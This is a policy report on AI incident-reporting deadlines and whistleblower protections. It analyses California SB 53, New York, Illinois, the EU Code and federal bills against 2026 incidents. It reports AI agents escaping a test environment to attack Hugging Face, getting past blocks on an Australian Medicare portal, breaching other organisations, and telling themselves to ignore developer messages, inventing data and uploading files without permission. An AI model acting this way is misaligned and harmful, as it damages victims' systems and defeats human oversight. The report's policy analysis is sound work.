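Aviation separates learning from punishment by letting pilots, controllers and mechanics report mistakes and near misses confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA has run this system since 1976 and now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. It removes the names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within 10 days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Airlines must report accidents immediately to a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand evidence.

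Confidentiality would work less well for an AI developer whose agent has broken into a hospital's computer systems than it does for a pilot who nearly landed on the wrong runway. The hospital needs to know about the break-in, whereas everyone can learn from the pilot's mistake without knowing who made it.

### Whether reporting and repair deadlines reduce harm

Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti studied American breach-notice laws in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011). Because states adopted these laws in different years, the researchers could compare changes in identity theft between states that had just adopted one and states that had not. Using consumer complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, they estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

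The estimate may be too low, because people who receive a breach notice are more likely to spot a theft and complain. It could instead be too high, because states that passed notification laws may have been fighting identity theft in other ways at the same time. The effect is modest but believable, since people who receive a notice can block new credit in their name, and companies have a reason to protect data better if they would have to admit losing it.

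The study supports a duty to tell victims, but it is little help in deciding how long the deadline should be. Most of the early state laws required notice without unreasonable delay rather than within a fixed number of days, so the study can't show whether 72 hours works better than 15 days.

Repair deadlines appear to have had a larger effect. In 2015 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to fix critical flaws in their internet-facing systems within 30 days of hearing about them. The department later said the average repair time had fallen from about 150 days to about 20. It had also begun scanning the agencies' systems and sending them regular lists of unrepaired flaws, which probably accounts for part of the improvement.

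A second order, in 2021, set deadlines for fixing flaws that attackers were already exploiting, often two weeks for new ones. In 2023 the government's cybersecurity agency said organisations fixed these flaws an average of nine days faster than other flaws, and 36 days faster on internet-facing systems. Agencies would have hurried to fix flaws under active attack even without deadlines, so the deadlines don't explain the whole difference.

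Both orders dealt with problems that an outsider could find with a scan and that usually had a known fix. An AI developer can rebuild a leaky test system by a fixed date, but nobody knows how to guarantee that by then a model will have stopped looking for ways around its restrictions. A deadline for containment, such as shutting down the agents involved, would be much easier to meet and to check than a deadline for a lasting repair.

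### The deadlines for AI developers

The deadlines for AI developers range from 24 hours to 15 days.

| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Optional amendment |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Optional amendment |
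| Illinois SB 315 | From 1 January 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Not specified in METR's summary |
| EU Code of Practice | In force for signatories | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | Updates at least every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution |
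| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | 72 hours | Left largely to later regulations |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in Congress | 15 days | The government could inspect and order the company to keep records |
| California expert panel | Recommendation, November 2026 | 48 hours | Needs legislation |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists New York's shorter deadline and "reasonable belief" standard among the main differences between its law and California's. In Illinois, companies will report to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. The AI Kill Switch Act has a 15-day deadline, according to Thubron's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill*. Jefferson Public Radio reports that California's panel wants the state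 to shorten its deadline and widen the range of reportable incidents.

The 24-hour reports can go to the police or another suitable authority instead of the office that handles ordinary incident reports. For instance, if a model has helped someone plan a poisoning for that evening, the developer should call the police.

The EU Code requires the most follow-up after the first report. According to METR's summary, the final report must analyse the root cause, describe the chain of events and list the measures the company took or recommends. In California and New York, a developer that learns more "may" file an amended report, so it could comply by sending a short description on the last permitted day and nothing afterwards.

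The public will learn little from the state reports. The text of California's law in Counsel Stack, a legal database, exempts them from public-records requests and requires the state to publish only an anonymised summary each year, starting in January 2027. New York's first summary is due a year later. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear what will follow a report. California's emergency office must review developers' reports, but the reporting section doesn't require it to investigate them. The FRONTIER Act would likewise collect reports without giving the receiving office any power to demand documents.

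### What counts as reportable

California defines a critical safety incident as one of four things:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

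New York and Illinois use nearly the same definitions of an incident. Three of the four categories require actual harm. If a foreign spy agency copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the first category would not require a report until someone was hurt. By then the agency might have used the model for months. The EU Code would require a report within five days, and the FRONTIER Act within 72 hours, because both treat the theft itself as an incident.

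A danger that has not yet led to an incident can also go unreported. LawAI notes that companies don't have to tell California's emergency office about a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. The developer in the earlier example, whose model occasionally explains how to make a virus more contagious, has probably not had a critical safety incident if nobody has used the answers. Officials might still learn of some dangers because large developers must send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

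The EU's categories also have gaps. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki. The episode did not fit cleanly into the Code's categories of security breach or serious harm, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI staff knew about the episode but chose not to disclose it, and the company later said it was not a security incident.

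The FRONTIER Act would cover many more cases. Its definition includes any loss of control of a model, with no minimum number of injuries or amount of damage. An agent that escaped from a closed test environment would probably qualify, even if it did nothing once outside. Regulators would hear about near misses, which are far more common than disasters and can reveal the same weaknesses.

But a company that runs thousands of agents might have to file several reports a day, and the bill provides no money for the office that would read them. A broad definition also gives companies a reason to train their models until the reportable behaviour disappears. This training might teach the models to behave better or to misbehave only when they aren't monitored, and either would reduce the number of reports. A sensible compromise would be to require companies to report serious near misses within days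 and the rest in a monthly file, as NHTSA's original order required for minor crashes of driverless cars.

### The incidents of 2026

Most of the year's known incidents became public weeks or months after they happened.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When others found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July; OpenAI disclosed its agents' role on 21 July |
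| An OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August | The agency received an email on 10 September; the public learned in late September |
| Anthropic's models breached three organisations | From April | By 30 July | Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July |
| Google's Gemini breached three companies | May | By September | Google disclosed the breaches in September, after questions from a newspaper |
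| OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki | Spring | Weeks before the news reports | Reuters reported it in early September |

The Hugging Face attack took place while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities. The agents got out of a supposedly closed environment and accessed a limited amount of private data. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. OpenAI said it regards this as its most severe incident of the kind, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

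Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. OpenAI disclosed its role a day after identifying its agents, so it would have met even California's proposed 48-hour deadline if it had also told the state. A deadline would have made no difference here, but better monitoring might have stopped the attack on the first day.

The delay was much longer when the victim didn't notice. Anthropic found its three breaches only when it reviewed old test runs, up to four months after the first one. Google's became public about four months after they happened. Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also disclosed incidents months later, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. CNA reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into the RubyGems software repository, only after outsiders reported them.

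Searching old records is expensive. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, and that it has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. OpenAI can afford this, but a company that has not yet had a public scandal may see little reason to pay for a similar search, and a deadline will not force it to.

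The table probably understates typical delays because it includes only incidents that someone has found. If an agent broke into a company in October and the developer does not discover it until next March, the case is missing from the table today.

Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic precautions would have prevented a good number of these incidents. Kai Chen, who leads OpenAI's alignment research, blamed both weak internal controls and models that improved faster than the company expected. If the experts are right, a root-cause report would be more useful to other developers than a quick first notice, because they could learn from it which precautions had failed.

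### The Medicare breach under each law

On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got past repeated blocks on a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's Medicare health insurance. It retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI says it found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records. The Australian government published almost 100 pages of messages about the case on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on them to reconstruct what happened after the breach.

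OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened. The company emailed Services Australia 29 days later, on 10 September, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff there first saw the email about 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, 88 days after the breach. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts 84 days from the breach to the email because the breach began on 18 June in American time.

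Before the messages came out, the public knew only that OpenAI had discovered the breach in August. If it had done so on or after 26 August, it would have met California's 15-day deadline. The documents rule out a discovery that late, unless a lawyer could argue that writing up a breach is not the same as discovering it. The email came 26 days after a 72-hour deadline and 14 days after a 15-day deadline.

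With a 72-hour deadline, the portal would have gone offline around 20 August instead of 15 September, assuming the agency took just as long to respond. If OpenAI had detected the break-in and emailed within 48 hours, as it later did in New South Wales, the portal could have gone offline before the end of June.

Whether the deadlines would have applied is another matter.

| Law or proposal | Would it have covered the breach? | Deadline after discovery |
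|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Probably not: it injured nobody, and the agent got around the website's blocks rather than deceiving OpenAI | 15 days |
| New York and Illinois | Probably not, for the same reasons, even if the laws had been in effect | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Doubtful: it might count as a serious cybersecurity breach, but it involved an internal model and an Australian victim | 5 days |
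| FRONTIER Act | Arguably, as a loss of control | 72 hours |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Unclear: the agent may have pursued an unintended goal, but the bill excludes structured testing, and OpenAI called the work an internal evaluation | 15 days |
| California panel's proposal | Only if legislators also widen the definition | 48 hours |

Even the rules that might have covered the breach require a report to the developer's own regulator, not to Services Australia, which needed the warning. California's emergency office or attorney general may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, but the law does not list foreign governments or the companies whose systems an agent has entered. A developer could therefore meet California's deadline while the portal in Australia stayed open.

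Other laws may require notice to victims in some cases, particularly when an agent has copied personal data, but the frontier AI laws should not rely on them. A duty to notify a system's owner when a model has entered it without permission would have helped more in this case than a shorter deadline for telling the state. Kwon agreed at the hearing that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not sent the email.

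### Early, incomplete reports or late, complete ones

OpenAI delayed its email because it wanted to understand the facts first. Kwon has since called this a mistake. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes him as saying "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He said OpenAI now notifies affected parties immediately and sends them regular updates, and that it would support mandatory reporting.

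The company's original reason had some merit, because an early notice may name the wrong system or describe a harmless event, and the recipient has to check it. Services Australia's public inbox receives hoaxes, and its staff needed several days and help from specialist testers to confirm a real weakness. Suppose a developer sends 100 early warnings, 10 of which are real, and each costs its recipient $5,000 to check. The recipients spend $500,000 in all, or $50,000 for each real break-in. A hospital would pay that to fix a vulnerability in its network a month sooner, but the owner of an abandoned hobby site might not.

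The right timing also depends on who receives the report. The owner of the affected system should hear first, because it can fix the weakness or take the system offline. A regulator can wait a day or two longer, but it should hear in time to check whether the same agent has entered other systems. The public can usually wait until the owner has fixed the weakness, since an earlier announcement could help criminals find it. While the Medicare breach was still secret, a Services Australia official planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without the agency's agreement.

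Secrecy of this kind needs a limit, because the victim may also want to avoid embarrassment. The news took nine days from OpenAI's email to reach the prime minister's office, and officials were discussing media coverage before they had told Australia's AI Safety Institute. A fixed date for publication would prevent the two sides from agreeing to keep an incident secret indefinitely. A regulator could postpone that date if the weakness was still open.

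Short deadlines are therefore reasonable if the first report can be brief and the company must complete it later. The EU Code meets both conditions, but the laws in California and New York allow a brief first report without requiring the company to complete it. Cruise's case shows why the duty to complete a report must be enforceable. A company can't be blamed for not yet knowing what caused a crash, but Cruise left out something it knew. If the reporting form had required a description of what happened after the first impact, the omission would have been harder to excuse. AI regulators could likewise ask which outside systems the model entered and whether the owners of those systems know.

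### OpenAI's disclosure framework

On 16 September, six days after its email to Services Australia, OpenAI announced a procedure for disclosing what it calls misalignment, meaning behaviour by its models that people did not intend. Any employee can flag a suspected case. Safety and alignment teams then put it on one of three tracks:

| Track | Deadline for public report |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
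| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases that involve other organisations | No fixed deadline |

The framework covers much more than the state laws do. It applies to unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, from development to deployment. An incident doesn't have to cause harm or form part of a pattern to be covered, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. OpenAI publishes the reports, while California keeps individual ones confidential.

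OpenAI released six reports with the framework. In one, an unreleased model had added instructions to its own notes telling it to ignore its developer's messages, and OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. In others, models invented missing financial data or uploaded files to public websites without permission. The earliest case dated from October 2025, about 11 months before OpenAI released the report on it. California's law would probably not have required reports on most of these cases, though the one involving the model's notes comes close to the law's category for deceptive models.

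CNA reports that OpenAI described the six cases as an initial set that did not reflect the full range or severity of cases the framework covers. They therefore can't be used to estimate how often OpenAI's models misbehave.

The Medicare breach was not among them, although OpenAI had known about it for at least five weeks. It would have belonged on the slowest track because it involved another organisation. That track makes sense for publication, since a victim may need time to fix its system, and OpenAI says it will publish an initial notice as soon as possible. But the company can postpone details for security or legal reasons and decides when those reasons no longer apply, so the deadline is weakest in the cases where outsiders have the most at stake.

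OpenAI can also change or abandon the framework, as it has changed earlier safety policies. Chen said the company acted voluntarily because there was no industry-wide standard, and that he hoped its work would inform regulations. Legislators could adopt the framework's broad definition of an incident and add a final date for the third track. California is suing OpenAI over its agents' attacks, and the lawsuit may make OpenAI's lawyers more cautious about what the company publishes.

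The framework depends on employees to notice and flag odd behaviour. An employee who thinks a case should be public can appeal to OpenAI's senior leadership if colleagues disagree. The appeal stays within the company, so if senior leaders also refuse, the employee must either keep quiet or go to someone outside.

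## Protections for whistleblowers

Employees who report dangers at an AI company risk losing their jobs, and whistleblower laws reduce that risk. Research on corporate fraud suggests that employees expose a sizeable share of it, and that more of them come forward when the law pays them. But American whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report violations of law, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal. California's frontier AI law protects some reports of dangers that break no law, but only from employees who work on risk. No American law clearly protects an AI worker who reports such a danger to the press.

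### The parts of a whistleblower law

Two American financial laws are the usual models for protecting AI whistleblowers. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after an accounting scandal destroyed the energy company Enron, and the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, after the financial crisis. Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees who report misconduct from punishment, and Dodd-Frank also pays them. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that each law came only after a catastrophe that insiders had not reported.

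| | Sarbanes-Oxley | Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees of listed companies and of their contractors | Anyone who reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |
| What they may report | Conduct they reasonably believe is fraud or a breach of securities rules | Possible breaches of securities law |
| Whom they may tell | A federal agency, Congress or a supervisor | The SEC |
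| How they claim | Complaint to the Department of Labor within 180 days | Lawsuit in federal court, usually within six years |
| Remedies | Their job back, lost pay with interest, and legal costs | Their job back, double the lost pay, and legal costs |
| Anonymity | Listed companies must accept anonymous complaints about accounting | Anonymous reports through a lawyer |
| Reward | None | 10–30% of the penalties collected, if these exceed $1 million |
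| Secrecy agreements | Employees can't sign away their rights | An SEC rule bans agreements that impede reports to it |

Workers can lose their protection by telling the wrong person. Boeing dismissed two auditors after they told the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer* that they considered the controls over the company's accounts weak. In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect them, because newspapers are not on its list of recipients. Paul Somers, a manager at the property company Digital Realty, reported his concerns only inside the company. He lost his Dodd-Frank claim at the Supreme Court in 2018 because he had not told the SEC before the company dismissed him. METR suggests that AI workers consult a lawyer before they report anything, even internally.

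The burden of proof matters because employers seldom put a retaliatory motive in writing. Suppose an engineer reports a danger in March, and in April the company dismisses her for filing her expenses late. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, she has to show that her report probably contributed to the decision. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway, for example by showing that it dismissed other people for late expenses. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2024 that she doesn't have to prove that the company meant to retaliate.

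A right to report is of little use to someone who has signed an agreement not to report. The SEC can punish a company for the wording of such an agreement, even if nobody has tried to report anything. In January 2024, J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay $18 million over settlements that stopped clients from contacting the SEC on their own initiative.

### What studies of corporate fraud found

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Of the frauds that management did not reveal itself, employees exposed 17%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. Of the employees whose names were public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly.

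Money seems to encourage people to report. Under the False Claims Act, a whistleblower can receive 15–30% of what the government recovers from a company that has defrauded it. These rewards are especially important in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry and 14% in the others. Health care differs from other industries in other ways too, so the gap may not be entirely due to money.

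*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), by Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, tests the effect of paying whistleblowers more. It uses appeals court rulings that made False Claims Act lawsuits more rewarding in some parts of the United States than in others. Where the rewards grew, whistleblowers filed more lawsuits and the Justice Department spent longer investigating them. The government also joined a larger share of the lawsuits, and a larger share ended in a settlement. Both shares should have fallen if the money had mainly attracted people with worthless claims.

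Companies also appear to behave better after an allegation. Jaron Wilde (2017) compared companies whose employees had filed whistleblower complaints under Sarbanes-Oxley with similar companies that had faced none. For at least two years afterward, the accused companies misreported their accounts less often and avoided tax less aggressively than the others. Employees may be most likely to complain when misconduct is at its worst, so some of these companies would probably have improved anyway.

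Most whistleblowers first report a problem inside their company. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) analysed more than a million reports that employees of American listed companies had made through internal systems such as hotlines. Companies that received more reports had fewer legal problems later. An increase of one standard deviation in reports (a typical difference between companies) was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over three years. This may only be because well-run companies both encourage reports and get sued less. Still, the result suggests that a large number of reports is more often a sign of trust than of trouble at the company.

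The evidence on legal protection is less encouraging. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), Richard Moberly examined more than 700 decisions from the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley. Employees won only 3.6% of the cases that government investigators decided and 6.5% of those that went to appeal. Some complaints deserved to fail, and some employees settled, but many lost on legal technicalities, such as missing the deadline, then 90 days, or working for a subsidiary that was not itself listed. Congress fixed both problems in 2010.

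### Dangers that break no law

The finding most likely to apply to AI is that insiders learn of misconduct that official monitors miss. Outsiders can see even less of an unreleased model than of a company's accounts, so the probability of detection in the earlier deterrence formula depends even more on insiders' reports.

The evidence on rewards is harder to apply. Under Dodd-Frank and the False Claims Act, whistleblowers are paid out of the money a company owes for breaking the law, so there is nothing to share if the company has broken no law. A legislature could pay rewards from a public fund, but officials would have to decide how much to pay for a warning about a disaster that might never have happened.

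Investigators would also find it harder to judge a safety warning than a report of falsified accounts, which they can compare with bank records. A researcher who warns that a new training method will teach models to hide their reasoning is making a prediction, and other competent researchers may disagree with her.

A study of workplace safety is closer to the AI case. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found in *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021) that workers filed more safety complaints with the federal regulator when their states raised unemployment benefits. Fear of losing income seems to keep people quiet about physical dangers as well as fraud. But these workers could usually point to a safety standard their employer had broken.

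Federal law has no equivalent protection for people who report most AI risks. Federal employees are protected when they report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if no law has been broken, but most private workers are protected only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw that the company's agents could break out of their test environment, as they did before they attacked Hugging Face. It is unclear whether any existing law would have protected her if she had warned the government.

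New safety duties can partly fill this gap. When a law requires a developer to follow its own framework, an employee who reports that the developer broke a commitment in it is also reporting a violation of law. Each added legal duty therefore expands what employees can safely report.

### The state laws

Under California's SB 53, any employee in the state may report a violation, such as a false statement about catastrophic risk, a missing incident report or a breach of the company's framework. Only "covered employees", who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, may report a danger that breaks no law. LawAI says this group could include everyone who works on information security or only the few people who work on catastrophic risks, and that a court may have to decide.

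The danger must also be catastrophic under the law's definition. This part of the law would not protect a safety engineer who thinks a model could contribute to 40 deaths, since the threshold is more than 50. LawAI expects the threshold to discourage reports, because nobody can calculate the exact harm from a new kind of risk.

Even if a danger involves no violation of law, a covered employee may report it to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate. The list does not include the state's Office of Emergency Services, although companies send their incident reports there. The attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and so may not be able to do much about the danger.

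The protection is fairly strong on paper. According to the text of the law on FindLaw, the burden of proof is like that in Sarbanes-Oxley. A court can issue a temporary order against the retaliation before it decides the case, and the order stays in force during an appeal. When considering an order, the court must take into account whether the company's conduct would frighten other covered employees into silence. But the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in within 11 minutes. A lawsuit by the employee would be a much greater deterrent.

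Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* explains that the company must update the employee every month and share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing. The anonymity may offer little protection, because if only four covered employees work on a model, managers can probably guess which of them complained. LawAI notes that the law does not explicitly forbid managers from trying to identify the employee.

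SB 53 does not protect contractors. A California State Assembly analysis lists their removal among the bill's amendments. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late changes narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. AI companies often hire contractors to attack models and evaluate their safety, so the law leaves out some of the people most likely to find a danger. Governor Newsom's expert panel has recommended covering contractors and former employees, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

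Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that Illinois uses the same definition of a covered employee. The state adds its emergency agency to the list of those who can receive reports. Employees can also call the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline. The bill text published by the Illinois General Assembly exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests. It omits California's provisions on burden of proof, temporary court orders and legal fees, and creates no new right to sue.

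Employees in Illinois can also use the state's general Whistleblower Act. Since 2025 it has protected workers who tell a supervisor or public body about a substantial and specific danger, even if no law is broken. The frontier AI law extends the act to good-faith disclosures of any violation of the new AI rules. METR notes that this addition doesn't specify who may receive the disclosure, so it might protect an employee who reports a violation to the press.

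New York's RAISE Act originally protected employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the attorney general. Legislators removed the whole section in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The removal reduced protection less than it might seem, because New York's general labour law already protects contractors and former employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. According to LawAI, a significant risk to even one person can be enough. New York's general law therefore protects more people, and more kinds of warning, than California's AI law does.

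### The European directive and the federal bill

The EU's whistleblowing directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects employees, contractors, former workers and job applicants, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. An employer that punishes someone who has made a report must prove that it had another reason. In November 2025, the AI Office opened an online reporting tool that accepts anonymous messages.

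An engineer in San Francisco can use the tool too, but METR says the directive gives enforceable protection only to people whose contracts fall under EU law. Developers that signed the EU's Code of Practice committed to a healthy risk culture, and one example the Code gives is not retaliating against employees who report systemic risks to the authorities. If the engineer's company has signed, she could appeal to that commitment, but she would have no claim under the directive.

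US Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report a substantial and specific danger from AI to public health, public safety or national security, whether or not the danger is illegal. It would also protect people who report security flaws that could let someone steal AI technology. Sayidali and colleagues say the bill requires only a reasonable belief, covers internal and external reports, and prevents companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration. It offers no rewards for reporting.

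The bill has not passed. Grassley tried to get it through the Senate by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June he and Chris Coons, a Democrat, had proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers were still negotiating additions to the defence bill in November. If neither route succeeds by early January, supporters will have to start again in the new Congress.

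Congress could also leave AI workers less protected if it overrode the whistleblower sections of state frontier laws without passing Grassley's protections, because workers would then have to rely on general employment law. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) cites Trahan's office as saying that the original FRONTIER Act would bring the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. Trahan's November outline would reduce the risk to workers by letting stricter state laws remain in force.

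### A contractor who tells a journalist

Suppose a developer hires a contractor for six months to test its agents. She notices that the company's most capable agents run all night with nobody monitoring them. This is dangerous but breaks no state law, because the company's framework never promised overnight monitoring. She tells a newspaper, and the company ends her contract.

| Law or proposal | Does it cover contractors? | Does it cover a legal danger? | Does it cover disclosure to a journalist? |
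|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | Yes, if catastrophic and reported by risk staff | No |
| California panel's proposal | Yes | Probably as now | Not among the reported recommendations |
| Illinois | Probably not | Yes, under the general law | Perhaps, but only for a violation |
| New York's general law | Yes | Yes, if substantial and specific | No |
| EU directive | Yes | Only if it defeats the purpose of EU rules | Yes, in some circumstances |
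| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes, according to Legal 500 | Yes | No |

She would probably lose in every American state. California's proposed extension would not help her, because she told a newspaper. She would have had a good case in New York if she had first raised the problem with the company and then gone to a public authority.

An employee who tells the press that her company leaves its AI agents unmonitored would have her best chance of protection in Europe. Leaving them unmonitored might breach the AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The EU Whistleblower Directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of EU rules without technically breaking them. To be protected, she would have to show either that the danger was imminent or that she had first told the authorities and nobody took appropriate action, normally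 within three months.

The European rule is a sensible compromise. Most warnings should go to someone who can investigate them without revealing the company's secrets. But an official may ignore a warning or have no power to act on it. Journalists have repeatedly prompted AI companies to act. Google disclosed its model's break-ins only after a newspaper asked about them, and OpenAI dropped its most restrictive exit agreements after press coverage.

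### Company policies since 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign although he had nearly $2 million at stake. After the press reported the terms, OpenAI released former employees from them.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to stop banning criticism about risks, create an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and independent experts, and support open criticism. They also asked companies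 not to punish employees who went public if no adequate channel existed.

OpenAI later published a policy on raising concerns, with an anonymous hotline. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only one of seven leading developers to have published its full whistleblowing policy. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to have an anonymous channel and to tell covered employees their rights, so part of the proposals in the letter is now compulsory there.

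It is hard to judge how well these policies work because concerns that managers resolve quietly never become public. The known disputes are also hard to interpret. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her departure was unrelated to her concerns.

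### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI said it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

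Korbak believes the real reason OpenAI fired him was that he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking. Researchers do this by reading the reasoning that models write down before they act, which can reveal misbehaviour that doesn't show in the final answer. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to preserve this ability. OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies. The researchers said in their open letter that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

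OpenAI replied on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. The statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, does not specify what information the researchers mishandled.

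In September, The Information published an article about security concerns over OpenAI's latest model. The researchers wrote that they were not the article's source, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026).

Outsiders can't tell from these statements which account is right. A developer may have a good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, and it may be unable to explain the decision publicly for privacy reasons. But the researchers say they weren't given the details even in private, which makes the company's account harder to test. OpenAI could answer much of the criticism by letting an independent reviewer examine the evidence and publish a conclusion.

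California's law would treat the two possible reasons for Korbak's dismissal differently. As a safety researcher, he was probably a covered employee. The law would protect his warnings to managers about monitoring if he had reasonable cause to believe the problem posed a catastrophic danger. If he showed that these warnings contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway. The law would not protect what he told METR, because an outside evaluator is not on its list of recipients. A company could therefore dismiss an employee for speaking too freely to its own safety evaluator without breaking this part of the law.

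This gap will matter more as evaluators begin to work inside AI companies, as OpenAI and Anthropic promised in September. Evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look. Wang wrote that the dismissals signaled to colleagues that they "could be next" if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three, employees who don't know exactly what is allowed will probably hold back even when they don't have to. Adding approved evaluators to the list of recipients would solve much of the problem. LawAI notes that evaluators themselves also have no protection from retaliation under SB 53.

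### Trade secrets, security and false alarms

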